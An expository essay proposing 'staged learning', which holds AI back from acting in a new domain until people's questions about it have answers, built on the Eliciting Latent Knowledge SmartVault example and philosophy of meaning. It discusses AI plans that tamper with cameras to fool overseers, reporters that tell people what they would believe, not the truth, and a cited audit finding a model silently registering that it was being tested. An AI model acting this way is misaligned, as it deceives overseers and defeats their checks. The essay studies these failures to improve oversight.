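# Letting people learn a new domain before AI acts in it: widening the range of questions that have answers

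## The problem and the proposal

Staged learning is a proposal to let advanced AI systems act in a new domain only after people have learned enough for their own questions about it to have right answers. People supervise an AI largely by asking what its plans will lead to, and the worry is that some of these questions may have no answer. An AI that could rebuild a brain one cell at a time, for example, might bring about conditions that nobody had in mind when they learned the word "alive". If people then asked "is the patient still alive?", even an honest AI would have no true answer to give.

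No single text sets out the whole scheme. Its parts come mainly from work on the related problem of how to get an AI to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave that problem its best-known form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety. Most of their argument uses a single example, an imaginary building.

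### The diamond in the vault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond, a camera, and many locks, motors and other devices that can combine to stop a thief. No person can work out how to operate them all, so an AI does it. The core of this AI is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system searches for actions whose predicted video would score well.

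The weakness is that people score only what the video shows. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets the same score as one that lets a thief take it while a screen in front of the camera shows a diamond. A powerful enough search may well find plans of the second kind. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors, and something has already gone wrong if the owner has to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

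A more direct remedy uses the predictor's internal computation. If the predictor can forecast what the camera will show after somebody tampers with it, that computation must contain information about the tampering. So the developers add a reporter, an extra output that draws on the same computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on scenes where they are sure of the answers themselves. This easy set might consist of scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The developers hope the reporter will go on giving true answers in hard scenes.

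It might not, because two different reporters would get full marks on the easy set. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and looks up which of the person's options they fall under. The other is the human simulator, which uses the video and the actions to work out what a person watching would believe, and reports that. When a theft is undetectable on camera, the translator's answer is "no, the diamond is gone" and the simulator's is "yes, it's there". The training data can't distinguish the two, and if the people who labelled it made mistakes, the simulator fits it better than the translator does because it reproduces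 those mistakes.

Later work has made this difficulty more precise but has not removed it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers training methods that reward only behaviour and do not favour one fully capable agent over another. It proves that such a method may always produce a simulator of the evaluator, even if all the feedback during training is correct, as long as the evaluator would make a mistake on some case outside training. The alternative is to look inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to turn another's internal activity into readable text, and a further model to rebuild the activity from that text. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found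 cases where the model internally registered that it was being tested but gave no sign of this in its output. Some details in the explanations are plainly false, so for now they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for settling them.

### Two ways to go without an answer

The translator's job is simple when a question such as "where is the diamond?" maps neatly onto a list of positions. It can be harder when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI models the world with different basic concepts from those people use. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who think in terms of solid objects and an AI that represents only atoms and empty space. They also imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing any individual's beliefs. They consider the tidy physical kind of mismatch unlikely and worry most about a messy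 kind that nobody could describe as a higher or lower level of the same model of the world. They point out that existing language models already contain a good deal of internal structure that researchers cannot recognise.

Having people adopt the AI's better model of the world would not solve the problem in the worst case, where the best model for predicting the video has no concept of "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted that model completely could predict every pixel and still not know how to say whether the diamond was there.

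Ontology mismatch is easy to confuse with a question having no answer. A physics of atoms has no entry for diamonds, but the atoms still determine whether the diamond is in the room. The question has a right answer, and the AI's model contains what is needed to find it, though the translation is long and hard to check. If the reporter answers such a question wrongly, the right answer has been withheld from the people asking. An answer is missing, rather than withheld, when the human concept doesn't determine one, so even a perfect translator would have nothing to translate into. Better elicitation methods can recover withheld answers but can't supply missing ones.

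Two diamond thefts in a footnote by Christiano and colleagues show the difference between lacking information and not knowing how to answer even with all of it. In one, a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and takes it. In the other, someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. After the quick swap, the answer to "is the diamond still here?" is "no", whether or not anyone knows it. After the slow one, a person could have a complete record of every atom and still be unsure how to answer. Christiano and colleagues call the slow swap a non-central example of robbery and set such cases aside.

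The formal work also sets them aside. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share one list of variables and that every question refers to exactly one variable. They ask what an honest answer would be if a question corresponded to nothing in the AI's model, but they leave this open. That case is the reverse of a missing answer, where people lack the concept.

### The determinate range

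A determinate question has a right answer, given what its words mean and how the world is, whether or not anyone knows that answer. The determinate range is the set of situations in which the human questions that matter are determinate. A situation falls outside the range when the words, as people now understand them, don't determine an answer. An unwatched vault in the dark is well inside the range, even though no one can see what it holds.

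Christiano and colleagues use the example of a chair to show that an AI's alien way of modelling the world does not by itself make a plain question unclear. Somebody sits in a chair at 7:05 and again at 7:06. Is it the same chair? The right answer is "yes", even though the AI might represent the world as constantly changing fields with no lasting objects. If a prankster had swapped the chair for an identical one in between, the right answer would be "no".

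In the exotic example, tiny machines take over the work of a patient's neurons one by one over some months, and her behaviour does not change. Is she still alive? A doctor could know what each machine does and have no answer, because the things that make someone count as alive have until now always been present or absent together, and in this patient only some of them are present.

But some questions about the patient still have answers. Christiano and colleagues imagine a man, Bob, who replies "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If a machine in his hollowed-out brain computed the reply and made his neurons produce it, then it is false that he said "Paris" because he learned it at school. Whether he said it for that reason has an answer, even if "is this still Bob?" no longer does. So whether a question has a determinate answer depends on the situation as well as the question, and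 the range of questions that have one depends on which questions people decide they can't do without.

The authors make good use of this by asking how something came to exist when it is unclear what it is. It may be unclear whether an object that an AI assembled from atoms counts as a strawberry. It is much clearer whether the object grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to plants that existed before any AI did anything strange. By insisting on ordinary histories, people can keep to questions that have answers without having to define a strawberry. But they would give up a lot if they insisted on this permanently. A cure for blindness that worked by a new mechanism would fail the test along with the dangerous things.

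### What learning could add

People's concepts change, and their questions can gain answers as a result. Christiano and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which an AI's model of influenza involves viruses while its overseers attribute the disease to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the overseers might ask whether there was miasma in the house. In a loose sense there was, because something real in the room produced the pattern that the overseers have learned to call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the better answer would be no. Beyond such clear cases, the concept of miasma is too vague to support definite statements, and Christiano and colleagues would not count an AI's answer about it as a failure of the elicitation method.

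We can extend their example. Once the overseers learn about germs, they can ask whether a guest was carrying the virus, and this question has an answer in many cases where the question about miasma had none. The range of questions that have answers grows because people have learned something, even if the AI has become no more honest.

Staged learning tries to do the same thing deliberately, and ahead of AI action instead of after it. As a procedure it has five steps, which the domain of AI-designed machines in living brains can illustrate:

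1. **Sort the questions.** People list what they would need to know before AI acts in the domain, and find out which of these questions already have answers there. "Is her heart beating?" does. "Is she still the one who remembers her childhood?" may not.
2. **Learn.** People study the domain until the unsettled questions acquire answers, or until they find better questions to ask in their place, as happened with miasma. AI may help with the science, but it does not yet act in the domain.
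3. **Check the learning.** People test whether the new understanding is real. They might see whether groups who studied separately reach the same verdict on cases that neither has met before.
4. **Open the domain.** People give AI permission to act in the kinds of situation that their questions now cover, and no further.
5. **Watch.** People go on asking their questions as AI acts, and withdraw the permission if the answers start to give out again.

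The order of the steps matters because if AI acted first, people would have to decide what they think of rebuilt brains while already living among people who have them, and perhaps while having one themselves. Some of those changes could not be undone.

### What the 2021 report supplies

The proposal takes its starting point and attitude from Christiano and colleagues, but not its procedure. The starting point is what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting true answers only to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about. They also accept a reporter that attributes such events to chance, as long as it does not describe a catastrophe as ordinary life.

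They think there is a good chance that this is enough for safety. They argue that a good future for people, at least to begin with, looks like people living recognisable lives. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong, and an AI should avoid that future without waiting to settle the question. It therefore never needs to get the unclear cases right. It needs to keep people safe and "give us space to grow up and become wiser", and it can leave the hard questions about what people want to their future selves. In the fuller version, each person leaves decisions to a slightly later and better-informed successor, and this chain of successors has difficulties of its own.

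For the proposal to work, the authors say, it must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while AI gathers resources on their behalf. People must also be content with AI that mostly waits for future humans to work out what is good, and meanwhile looks after the basics by present moral standards. The authors expect those future humans to become wiser by growing and learning in the same cautious, gradual way as people did before AI. Small errors at each step could add up and carry the process off course, but the authors consider that risk reasonable and more or less unavoidable, since anyone whose choices today shape who they are tomorrow already runs it.

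The report calls for answers only to questions that have determinate ones, and leaves it to human growth to widen that range. It contains no test of whether people have grown enough and no rule for what AI may do once they have. The sorting, checking and opening of domains are an attempt to reconstruct what that growth would have to involve if AI were to wait for it one domain at a time.

The reconstruction is also stricter than its source. Christiano and colleagues would let an AI carry out complex plans that nobody understands, as long as what happens to people stays recognisable, because they expect the AI to face rivals that will not hold back. Staged learning keeps AI out of the unfamiliar domain until people have caught up. This protects people better if harm could build up where nobody yet knows what to ask, but its disadvantages grow with every year the learning takes.

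## Sorting questions: which ones need new human learning

If AI has to wait while people learn, people should spend that time on questions that learning can help answer. Suppose a hospital is about to allow AI-designed machines in patients' brains, and its doctors write down everything they would want to know about a patient afterwards. Their questions will fall into four classes, depending on what is missing to answer them.

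1. Some answers exist but are hidden. "Is the diamond still in the vault?" is a question of this kind when a screen blocks the camera. People know exactly what they are asking and lack only a fact, so they need a better sensor or an honest reporter.
2. Some answers follow from the way people already use a word, though somebody has to work them out. Certain heart pumps push the blood round in a steady stream, and a patient who has one may have no pulse. A nurse who has always checked for life by feeling for a pulse might hesitate, but the patient is sitting up and complaining about her lunch. She is alive. A pulse was only ever evidence of life, and the nurse can see this by thinking about it.
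3. Some questions need a new concept. The overseers in the influenza example ask whether there was miasma in the house, and often they can't get a good answer until they learn about germs and ask something else.
4. Some questions need a decision, because no further fact would settle them. The organisers of a paragliding event let only licensed pilots fly, and then a very experienced pilot turns up from a country with different licences. They can read all her papers and still not know whether she counts as licensed. They have to choose, and they will choose according to what they want the rule to do.

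A rough way to tell these apart is to imagine giving someone a complete, truthful record of what happened and plenty of time to think. If she can answer straight away, the answer was only hidden. If she answers after some thought, and others who think about it agree, existing usage was enough to settle the question. If she is still stuck, she needs a concept or a decision. It is hard to know in advance which, because someone who has never heard of germs, for example, can't see that she lacks a concept. The best sign that a question needs a decision is that people can already describe the case in every way they find useful but still argue about a word.

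One object can raise questions of several classes. If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, people have to decide whether to call it a strawberry, and a botanist and a greengrocer might decide differently without either being mistaken. Christiano and colleagues ask instead about the strawberry's history, a question that has an answer, though the answer may be hidden.

Miasma is different because people who know about germs no longer need to decide what miasma was, so they stop asking. Narrow elicitation can leave both examples aside, but staged learning exists to deal with questions like these.

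### Words with several sharpenings

A simple model makes the idea of a determinate question more exact. A sharpening of a word is a precise meaning that fits how people already use the word and settles every case under discussion. Most words have many sharpenings. A statement is determinately true if it is true on all of them, and determinately false if it is false on all of them. If it is true on some and false on others, the question has no right answer, even if nine sharpenings out of ten give the same result.

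The word "mother" is a good example, which Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history the woman who bore a child had also produced the egg, and she usually raised the child too, so nobody had to say which of these made her the mother. Now suppose Anna provides the egg, Beth carries the pregnancy, Carol raises the child, and Dora is the midwife.

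| Statement | If the mother is whoever provided the egg | If she is whoever carried the pregnancy | If she is whoever raised the child | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is the mother | true | false | false | no right answer |
| Dora is the mother | false | false | false | false |
| One of Anna, Beth and Carol is the mother | true | true | true | true |

The last row shows that a word can leave the question people most want to ask unanswered and still support true statements about the same case. It is true that one of the three women is the mother, even though this isn't true of any particular one of them.

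New terms can help here. "Genetic mother" and "gestational mother" each have only one acceptable sharpening in this case, so "is Anna the genetic mother?" has the answer "yes". "Who is the real mother?" still has no answer, and Blackburn thinks it pointless to keep looking for one. A court that has to award custody must decide without one. Shapiro and Roberts describe three things a community can do with an unexpected case: rule it in or out, let the old word take on more than one sense, or coin new words.

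Learning can also remove a sharpening without adding a word. *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* (Jackman 2020) gives the example of gold. Before modern chemistry, the standard tests for gold included hammering it into shape and dissolving it in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Platinum passes these tests too. So "gold" had at least two acceptable sharpenings, one covering only gold and one covering both metals, and on the model the question "is this lump of platinum gold?" had no right answer. In the eighteenth century, chemists developed tests that separated the two. Platinum made up a tiny share of what people had been calling gold, and they came to treat it as something one might mistake for gold. The wider sharpening was no longer acceptable, so the question now had an answer, "no".

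The word "mass" worked well in physics for two centuries and then failed in a new domain. Newton's followers believed that an object's mass was the same however fast it moved, and that its momentum was its mass times its velocity. According to relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Proper mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, which gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity, is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. Hartry Field discussed the case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the Newtonians' word did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both.

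Nobody noticed because the two masses are almost equal at everyday speeds. For a lorry at thirty metres per second, they differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion. "The lorry has more mass than the bicycle" is true whichever mass is meant, and so is practically everything else a Newtonian engineer would have wanted to say. For a particle at 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25 per cent greater than proper mass. If someone had asked a Newtonian whether the particle gained mass as it sped up, his concept of mass would not have determined an answer. Once physicists had the two concepts, they could separate the two questions that the old concept had combined and answer both.

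An AI working at scales or speeds people have never dealt with could do the same to many ordinary words at once. So the fact that a word has long worked well in familiar conditions is weak evidence that it will still work in a new domain.

### Open texture

The model assumes that somebody can list the acceptable sharpenings, or at least the cases on which they might differ. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that nobody can do this for most words about the physical world, a feature he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the word applies.

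Waismann imagined going next door to check that a cat is there. He sees it, strokes it and gets it to purr. Then the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann asked whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He made the same point about gold. Chemists may define gold by its spectrum, and then a substance might turn up that passes every chemical test for gold and also gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann conceded that such things don't happen, but said that they might, and that people would then have to modify their definition.

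He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, and people can deal with that by agreeing that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't deal with open texture this way, because they don't know where the next doubtful case will come from. A stricter definition of "alive" would settle whether the brain machines people had already thought of are alive, but it might not settle the question for ones an AI designs ten years later.

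Waismann's examples mix points about meaning with points about knowledge, which a sorting scheme has to keep apart. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes him for not separating them satisfactorily. If the cat swells to the size of a house, part of the puzzle may be ignorance of what is going on inside it, which a biologist could perhaps clear up. Only what remains after that is a gap in the meaning of "cat". People who skip the biology may treat a question with an undiscovered answer as one that needs a decision, and then vote on something they could have found out.

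Some philosophers would exempt words like "gold" and "water". They think these words refer to real divisions in nature, and that later science will settle any case present speakers can't. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the metaphysics, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while botanists have reason to group them with oranges. Similarly, even if biology has a natural boundary near "alive", "harmed" or "the same person", a family at a bedside may have reasons to care about a different one.

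Shapiro and Roberts also observe that speakers often notice open texture when something they had taken for granted stops being true, such as that whoever bears a child also produced the egg. This suggests that people can look for trouble before AI acts by listing the features that have always occurred together in the cases where they use a word, and asking which of them the AI could separate. For "alive", the list might include a working metabolism, living brain tissue, memories of childhood and the ability to hold a conversation. Someone whose neurons were replaced by machines could lack living brain tissue but still have the other three. The list will never be complete, but it gives people a place to start learning.

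### Discovering an answer or creating one

Jackman shows that the answer to "is platinum gold?" could easily have been different, even with the same facts for chemists to discover. When prospectors found large deposits of platinum in South Africa in the 1920s, chemists could already tell the metals apart, so everyone called the new metal platinum. If the same deposits had come into circulation before modern chemistry, there might have been so much platinum in the world's "gold" that people would have ended up speaking of two kinds of gold, just as they speak of nephrite and jadeite as two kinds of jade. The answer would then have been "yes", although the atoms would have been the same.

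*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) gives an example that depends on the order in which people happened to explore Africa. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya. A few years later they gave the name "Chapman's zebra" to a different-looking type in what is now Zimbabwe. The two are races of a single species, but naturalists learned only later that they interbreed near the Zambezi river, where one gradually shades into the other. If naturalists had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have concluded that Grant's zebra lived across most of East Africa and changed gradually towards the south, and the name would have covered the whole species.

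Suppose someone said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet. The Kenyan animals have them and the Zimbabwean ones don't. So the statement is true if the name covers only the Kenyan race and false if it covers the species, and nothing anyone had said or done by 1820 determined which the name covered.

Jackman thinks the statement was true when the speaker made it. Later usage helped to determine what the name had meant from the start, much as later events determine which battle was the last of a war. Those events don't change the battle, but they make "the last battle" the right description of it. He calls a truth settled at a given moment if it holds on every course history could take from there. If the future was open in 1820, the truth about striped feet was not settled then, but it is now.

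He also limits how much later speakers can decide on behalf of earlier ones. They can settle what an old word meant only in a way that preserves enough of the firmly held beliefs and uses that went with it, and no rival interpretation may preserve significantly more. For example, English speakers once used "girl" for children of both sexes and now use it only for female children. This doesn't show that medieval parents were wrong about their sons, because the word has simply changed its meaning. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* adds that a later change bears on earlier meaning only if people made it because they had learned something, and not for convenience. This would be an important restriction on staged learning. If a company redefined "harm" so that its product passed a review, the change would have no bearing on what "harm" meant before,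 because nobody would have learned anything about harm.

One could instead say, as Field's account would, that the 1820 statement had no truth value and the name acquired a more exact meaning later. Jackman admits that there may be no conclusive argument for either view. The manuscript *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* challenges his view more directly. It argues that a speaker who thinks he has meant the same thing all along must already have some stable belief about the word, and that this belief would have to allow for events nobody could foresee. The objection has some force, but speakers may not need such a belief. People routinely use words like "arthritis" while leaving it to doctors to say which conditions they cover, and leaving it to later doctors doesn't seem to require much more foresight.

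The case for discovery is strongest when a word has few candidate meanings. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, compares this to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about five grams and the bag holds 51 grams, there are ten coins, because there can't be 10.2. Similarly, people can be quite wrong about a thing and still refer to it if no other candidate fits better. Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in ways that rest on contradictory beliefs, but they all mean the same city. Norton argues that words can keep their reference through large changes in theory when possible meanings are spread out like this, but that even a small change can shift a word's reference when they are packed closely together.

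Both kinds of case probably occur, and people won't always know beforehand which kind they face. Germs existed before anyone discovered them, so societies that had never been in contact could both have found them. But there was no comparable fact to discover about the limits of "Grant's zebra", which someone had to fix. So when two groups study a new domain separately and reach different verdicts, one of them may have made a mistake, or the domain may have left the choice open. Even the order of a few early encounters can matter. In an example from the philosopher Mark Wilson, islanders class aeroplanes with birds or apart from them depending on whether they first see one in the air or on the ground.

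The disagreement about the past matters less in practice than it might seem. Even if Jackman is right, an honest AI in 1820 could not have worked out which animals "Grant's zebra" covers from anything that had happened by then. At best, it could have predicted what naturalists would later say. An AI teaching people about a domain might make a similar prediction about what they will say, and its teaching might then make the prediction come true.

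Learning will never settle every question in a domain. Jackman grants that new cases can always arise on which existing usage is compatible with more than one verdict. He compares the commitment to definite meanings with the one judges make. Lawmakers who banned vehicles from a park may never have thought about electric wheelchairs, and no theory of what they intended will supply an answer for every possible machine. A judge still has to rule on the wheelchair in front of her, and she reads her ruling back into the old law. People who open a domain can likewise promise only to settle cases as they come to their attention.

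### An AI that extends concepts by itself

This human effort would be unnecessary if an AI could safely extend people's concepts beyond the cases they can label. One can argue against this possibility by supposing that such an automatic method exists and working out what else it could do.

A yes-or-no question, such as "is the diamond in the vault?", has a true answer in some set of cases. People can answer it without error in an easy subset of these cases, E, and can recognise whether a given case belongs to E. The method receives labelled cases from E and a full record of a predictor's internal computation, which contains enough information to answer at least some harder cases. It must use these to produce a reporter that meets two guarantees.

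The safety guarantee is that the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may still answer "no" when the true answer is "yes", but then people only pass up some good plans. The generalization guarantee is that the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside E. Either guarantee is easy to meet alone. A reporter that always answers "no" meets the first, and one that answers at random will eventually meet the second.

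Together, the two guarantees let people repeat the method. Let B₀ be the cases in E whose answer is "yes", and B₁ the cases in which the new reporter answers "yes". The safety guarantee means that the union B₀ ∪ B₁ contains no false "yes", and the generalization guarantee means that it has at least one member outside E. People can therefore add the new cases to the labelled data, enlarge E, train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and run the method again. Each round extends the reporter's reach without introducing an error. If a suitable predictor is always available while any case remains outside E, the process can stop only when E includes every case. The result would be an oracle that answers the question correctly everywhere, built from a limited set of simple examples.

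Having only one stopping point doesn't mean the process will reach it. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the labelled essays are all simple and no longer than 100,000 characters. A reporter could gain a few new cases in each round by accepting essays one character longer that end in one more blank space. It could continue forever without classifying a single difficult essay. Requiring every round to settle a fixed share of the remaining cases would prevent this, but that guarantee would be much harder to meet.

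The argument raises a puzzle about information, but it does not prove that such a method is impossible, because it yields no formal contradiction. When a case doesn't fit people's concepts, there are usually several sensible ways to extend them, and people choose between these according to what they care about, as the paragliding organisers did. An oracle that always extended a concept correctly would therefore need to know a great deal about human values. But its training data contained only factual questions with plain answers, so it is unclear where that knowledge would have come from.

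Having the reporter stop early doesn't help much. To stop in the right place, it would have to recognise which events, if understood, would lead people to revise their concepts, and that too depends on what people care about.

### The mirror-imaged dog

A pet dog needs surgery, which a robot will perform. One plan the AI considers would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would be in perfect order, but the dog would starve because it could not live on any food that now exists. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called chirality, and living things on Earth share the same handedness.

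Suppose the person who labelled the training cases has never heard of chirality. He asks whether the dog will be healthy, sees a sound heart and lungs, and approves the plan. The dog dies a few days later, and he orders an autopsy, which finds nothing wrong because all the organs look normal.

The owner would have exposed the plan if he had asked an ordinary question, such as "Will the dog be able to eat food from this planet?" The question has a determinate answer and he would have understood it at once, but he had no reason to think of it. So it would be better if a reporter did not extend "healthy" to the mirrored dog. But to be useful, it must still apply the word to a dog that has moved across the room or turned round. Moving, turning and mirroring are all simple geometrical operations, and the reporter can't tell from the geometry alone that mirroring is deadly.

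A general rule against mirroring wouldn't work either. If the AI mirrors the diamond in the vault, the diamond is still there and its owner has lost nothing, since mirroring affects none of the qualities people value in a diamond. A developer could add an exception for animals, but there would be some other transformation nobody had thought of. To identify which changes matter for dogs and which for diamonds, a reporter seems to need information about what people want from each.

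The word "healthy" arguably kept its meaning in this example, since anybody who thought about it would agree that an animal that can't digest any available food is not healthy. On this view, the owner lacked facts rather than a concept. The example is still a good argument for learning first, because without the idea of chirality he had no reason to suspect that a perfect copy of a dog might starve. Asking better questions about things he already knew of, such as the dog's organs, would not have revealed this, and studying biochemistry for a month would have helped the dog more.

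### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is that a true answer need not exist in every case. The argument starts by counting only cases in which the question has a "yes" or "no" answer, which leaves out, for instance, a diamond that someone has ground to dust. By the end, it is about an oracle that extends concepts into cases where it is doubtful how the words apply. If the argument included those cases from the beginning, there was never much reason to believe that suitable predictors would always be available. If it excluded them, the repetition stops where questions no longer have definite answers, and there is no need to explain how it goes further.

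A reporter could then answer "ambiguous" in the remaining cases, which might be enough for planning. An AI that must make sure nobody burns in a volcano doesn't need to decide whether every borderline arrangement of atoms is a person. It can choose a future in which there is clearly nobody in the volcano. Many cases that people can't label still have clear answers, including most of the thefts and tampering that people worry about.

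This seems to be the best of the replies, but the reporter must still avoid confidently answering "yes" when it should answer "ambiguous", as it might with the mirrored dog. It can act cautiously and accept only what follows closely from the training cases. But then the AI will turn down many useful plans, and less careful developers will have more capable systems.

A different reply is that repetition can't create information. Suppose a perfect reasoner has used Bayesian updating to work out from the original labels how probable each possible meaning of the question is. It has then extracted all the information in those labels, so it learns nothing by generating new labels from its own conclusions and training on them. Say it gives a 70 per cent chance that people would count a patient with a rebuilt brain as the same person. If it records its guess as a "yes" and treats that as evidence,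 its confidence goes up although nobody has told it anything new.

Defenders of the argument can agree, since they never offered repetition as a workable technique. They wanted to show that two innocent-looking guarantees lead to an implausible conclusion. They can add that if the original labels contained enough information, repetition might just be a slow way of making one large update. So the reply leaves open how much can be learned from a narrow set of labels, but it does show that more rounds can't make up for information the labels lack.

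Much also depends on the demand for perfect safety. A vault with twenty switches has about a million possible settings. If half of them are safe and a reporter wrongly approves one new setting in every 1,024, it will have made about 500 mistakes by the time it has worked through half a million, and each will have entered the training data as though it were true. Requiring several reporters with different sensors to agree reduces these mistakes only as far as the reporters' errors are independent, and reporters that learned from the same labels may well share a blind spot. None of the labellers had heard of chirality, whether they worked from camera footage or from sound.

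The argument's weakest premise, at least for present systems, may be that the AI learns about people only from a narrow set of factual labels. A language model trained on much of what people have written has learned that dog owners want their dogs to eat, and quite possibly that mirrored proteins are indigestible, so it might well flag the plan. But it could still give a false "yes". And if a case is so new that people have never formed a view about it, the text contains no view for the model to learn. A model could predict what people would say after studying the subject, but that prediction can't replace their studying it if what they would say depends on how they learn about it.

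### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, is more hopeful. He calls the task concept extrapolation. An AI should notice when a new situation separates features that went together in training, work out the ways the concept could extend to that situation, and either choose a cautious extension or ask a person. In terms of the model above, the AI would look for sharpenings that agree on all the old cases and disagree on the new one.

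In a typical test, every smiling face in the training pictures has the word "happy" written across it and every sad face has the word "sad". A classifier can label all of these pictures correctly using either the word or the expression, but the two conflict when a new picture shows a smiling face with "sad" written across it. An ordinary classifier will use one feature without indicating that the other also fit the training pictures, while a system built for concept extrapolation should find both and keep them separate.

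Armstrong and colleagues reported another result in 2023 with CoinRun, a simple video game. In the training levels the coin always lies at the far right, so an agent may learn to run right when its designers wanted it to fetch the coin. Their agent learned to go for the coin in levels where it lay elsewhere, without receiving any new reward information in those levels. This is evidence that software can detect some hidden ambiguities in a goal and handle them sensibly.

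The forks in these tests are easy, though, because people can already see and name both "coin" and "right-hand edge", and the designers knew from the start which they wanted. The paragliding organisers were in a similar position if every earlier pilot had been both licensed and experienced, or neither. A system could notice that the foreign pilot has one feature without the other and refer her case to the organisers. It would also need some reason to attend to licences and experience rather than to a coincidence, such as every unlicensed pilot so far being called John, Sarah or Kelly.

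In the dog example, the system would first have to represent handedness as a feature, and then treat a change in it as worth reporting even though handedness had never mattered in the training cases. It could then ask the owner whether he minds his dog being mirrored. He would probably say he sees no reason to mind, but his answer wouldn't be useful unless someone had first taught him some chemistry.

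## Ways to learn a domain with AI help

The dog's owner could have learned about chirality from a textbook, because chemists had already worked it out. If only an AI understands a domain, people need a way to produce the textbook. Christiano and colleagues discuss several ways to improve human understanding, though for the narrower purpose of giving the reporter better training data. A person who understands more can operate the SmartVault in cleverer ways and label more scenes correctly. The same methods could be used to help people learn a domain before AI acts in it.

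Christiano and colleagues test each method with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker looks for a plausible case in which the reporter gives a plainly false answer even though the predictor has the information for a true one. One such case is enough to reject the method. The method must also be competitive, meaning it uses only slightly more computation than training the same AI without safeguards. They set the standard this high because they fear that a method that works on today's AI may fail soon after AI overtakes people, and that developers will be tempted to skip a method that takes much more computation.

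### Human science without AI

People can start with what they already know. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could find by looking. An operator trying to fool the people watching thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator knows what she did, so she can label the scene correctly, and a reporter that simulates the observer will get it wrong.

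The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter scores perfectly because another person could follow any trick a human operator can think of, if the operator explained it. But it fails when the AI uses a fact about transistors that nobody knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. People would have to learn that fact before they could label the scene correctly.

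People might learn the domain through ordinary science, which has already given them the concepts of germs, chirality and two kinds of mass. This doesn't require them to trust an AI teacher. But it's slow, and Christiano and colleagues see no reason to think it could keep up with AI systems that learn extremely quickly.

### AI-assisted science

AI assistants could speed up science by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and explaining the results. But a dishonest assistant could teach people falsehoods, and they might not know enough to notice. Two proposals for dealing with this, debate and iterated amplification, try to reduce a hard question to smaller ones that people can judge for themselves.

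In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Its supporters hope that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If one system argues that the mirrored dog will be healthy, the other can point out that the dog's enzymes are the wrong shape for the molecules in dog food, as a left glove is for a right hand. The owner only has to judge whether this objection is sound, perhaps by asking for a test-tube experiment, instead of thinking of it himself.

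In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to AI assistants, and combines their answers. The person might split "Will the mirrored dog be healthy?" into "What does it eat?", "Which molecules does that food contain?" and "Can the dog's enzymes break them down?" Developers then train a new AI to answer as the person and the assistants did together. Copies of this AI become the assistants in the next round, and the person can then take on harder questions.

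Christiano and colleagues think that both proposals may fail. They find a counterexample even when they assume that the assistants do science well and describe the results honestly. It concerns the amount of computation needed. Developers train the predictor by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the numbers inside a network to improve its predictions. Nobody has to understand these changes, whereas science, even when AI speeds it up, improves human beliefs through changes that people can follow. There is no particular reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computation to acquire a given piece of knowledge.

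An assistant that can teach people everything the predictor has learned might cost far more to train than the predictor itself. If developers stay within a competitive budget, people will learn only part of it. A reporter can then simulate what these people would believe. It answers every training question correctly, but it gives a false answer if the AI tampers with the camera in a way that depends on the part they never learned.

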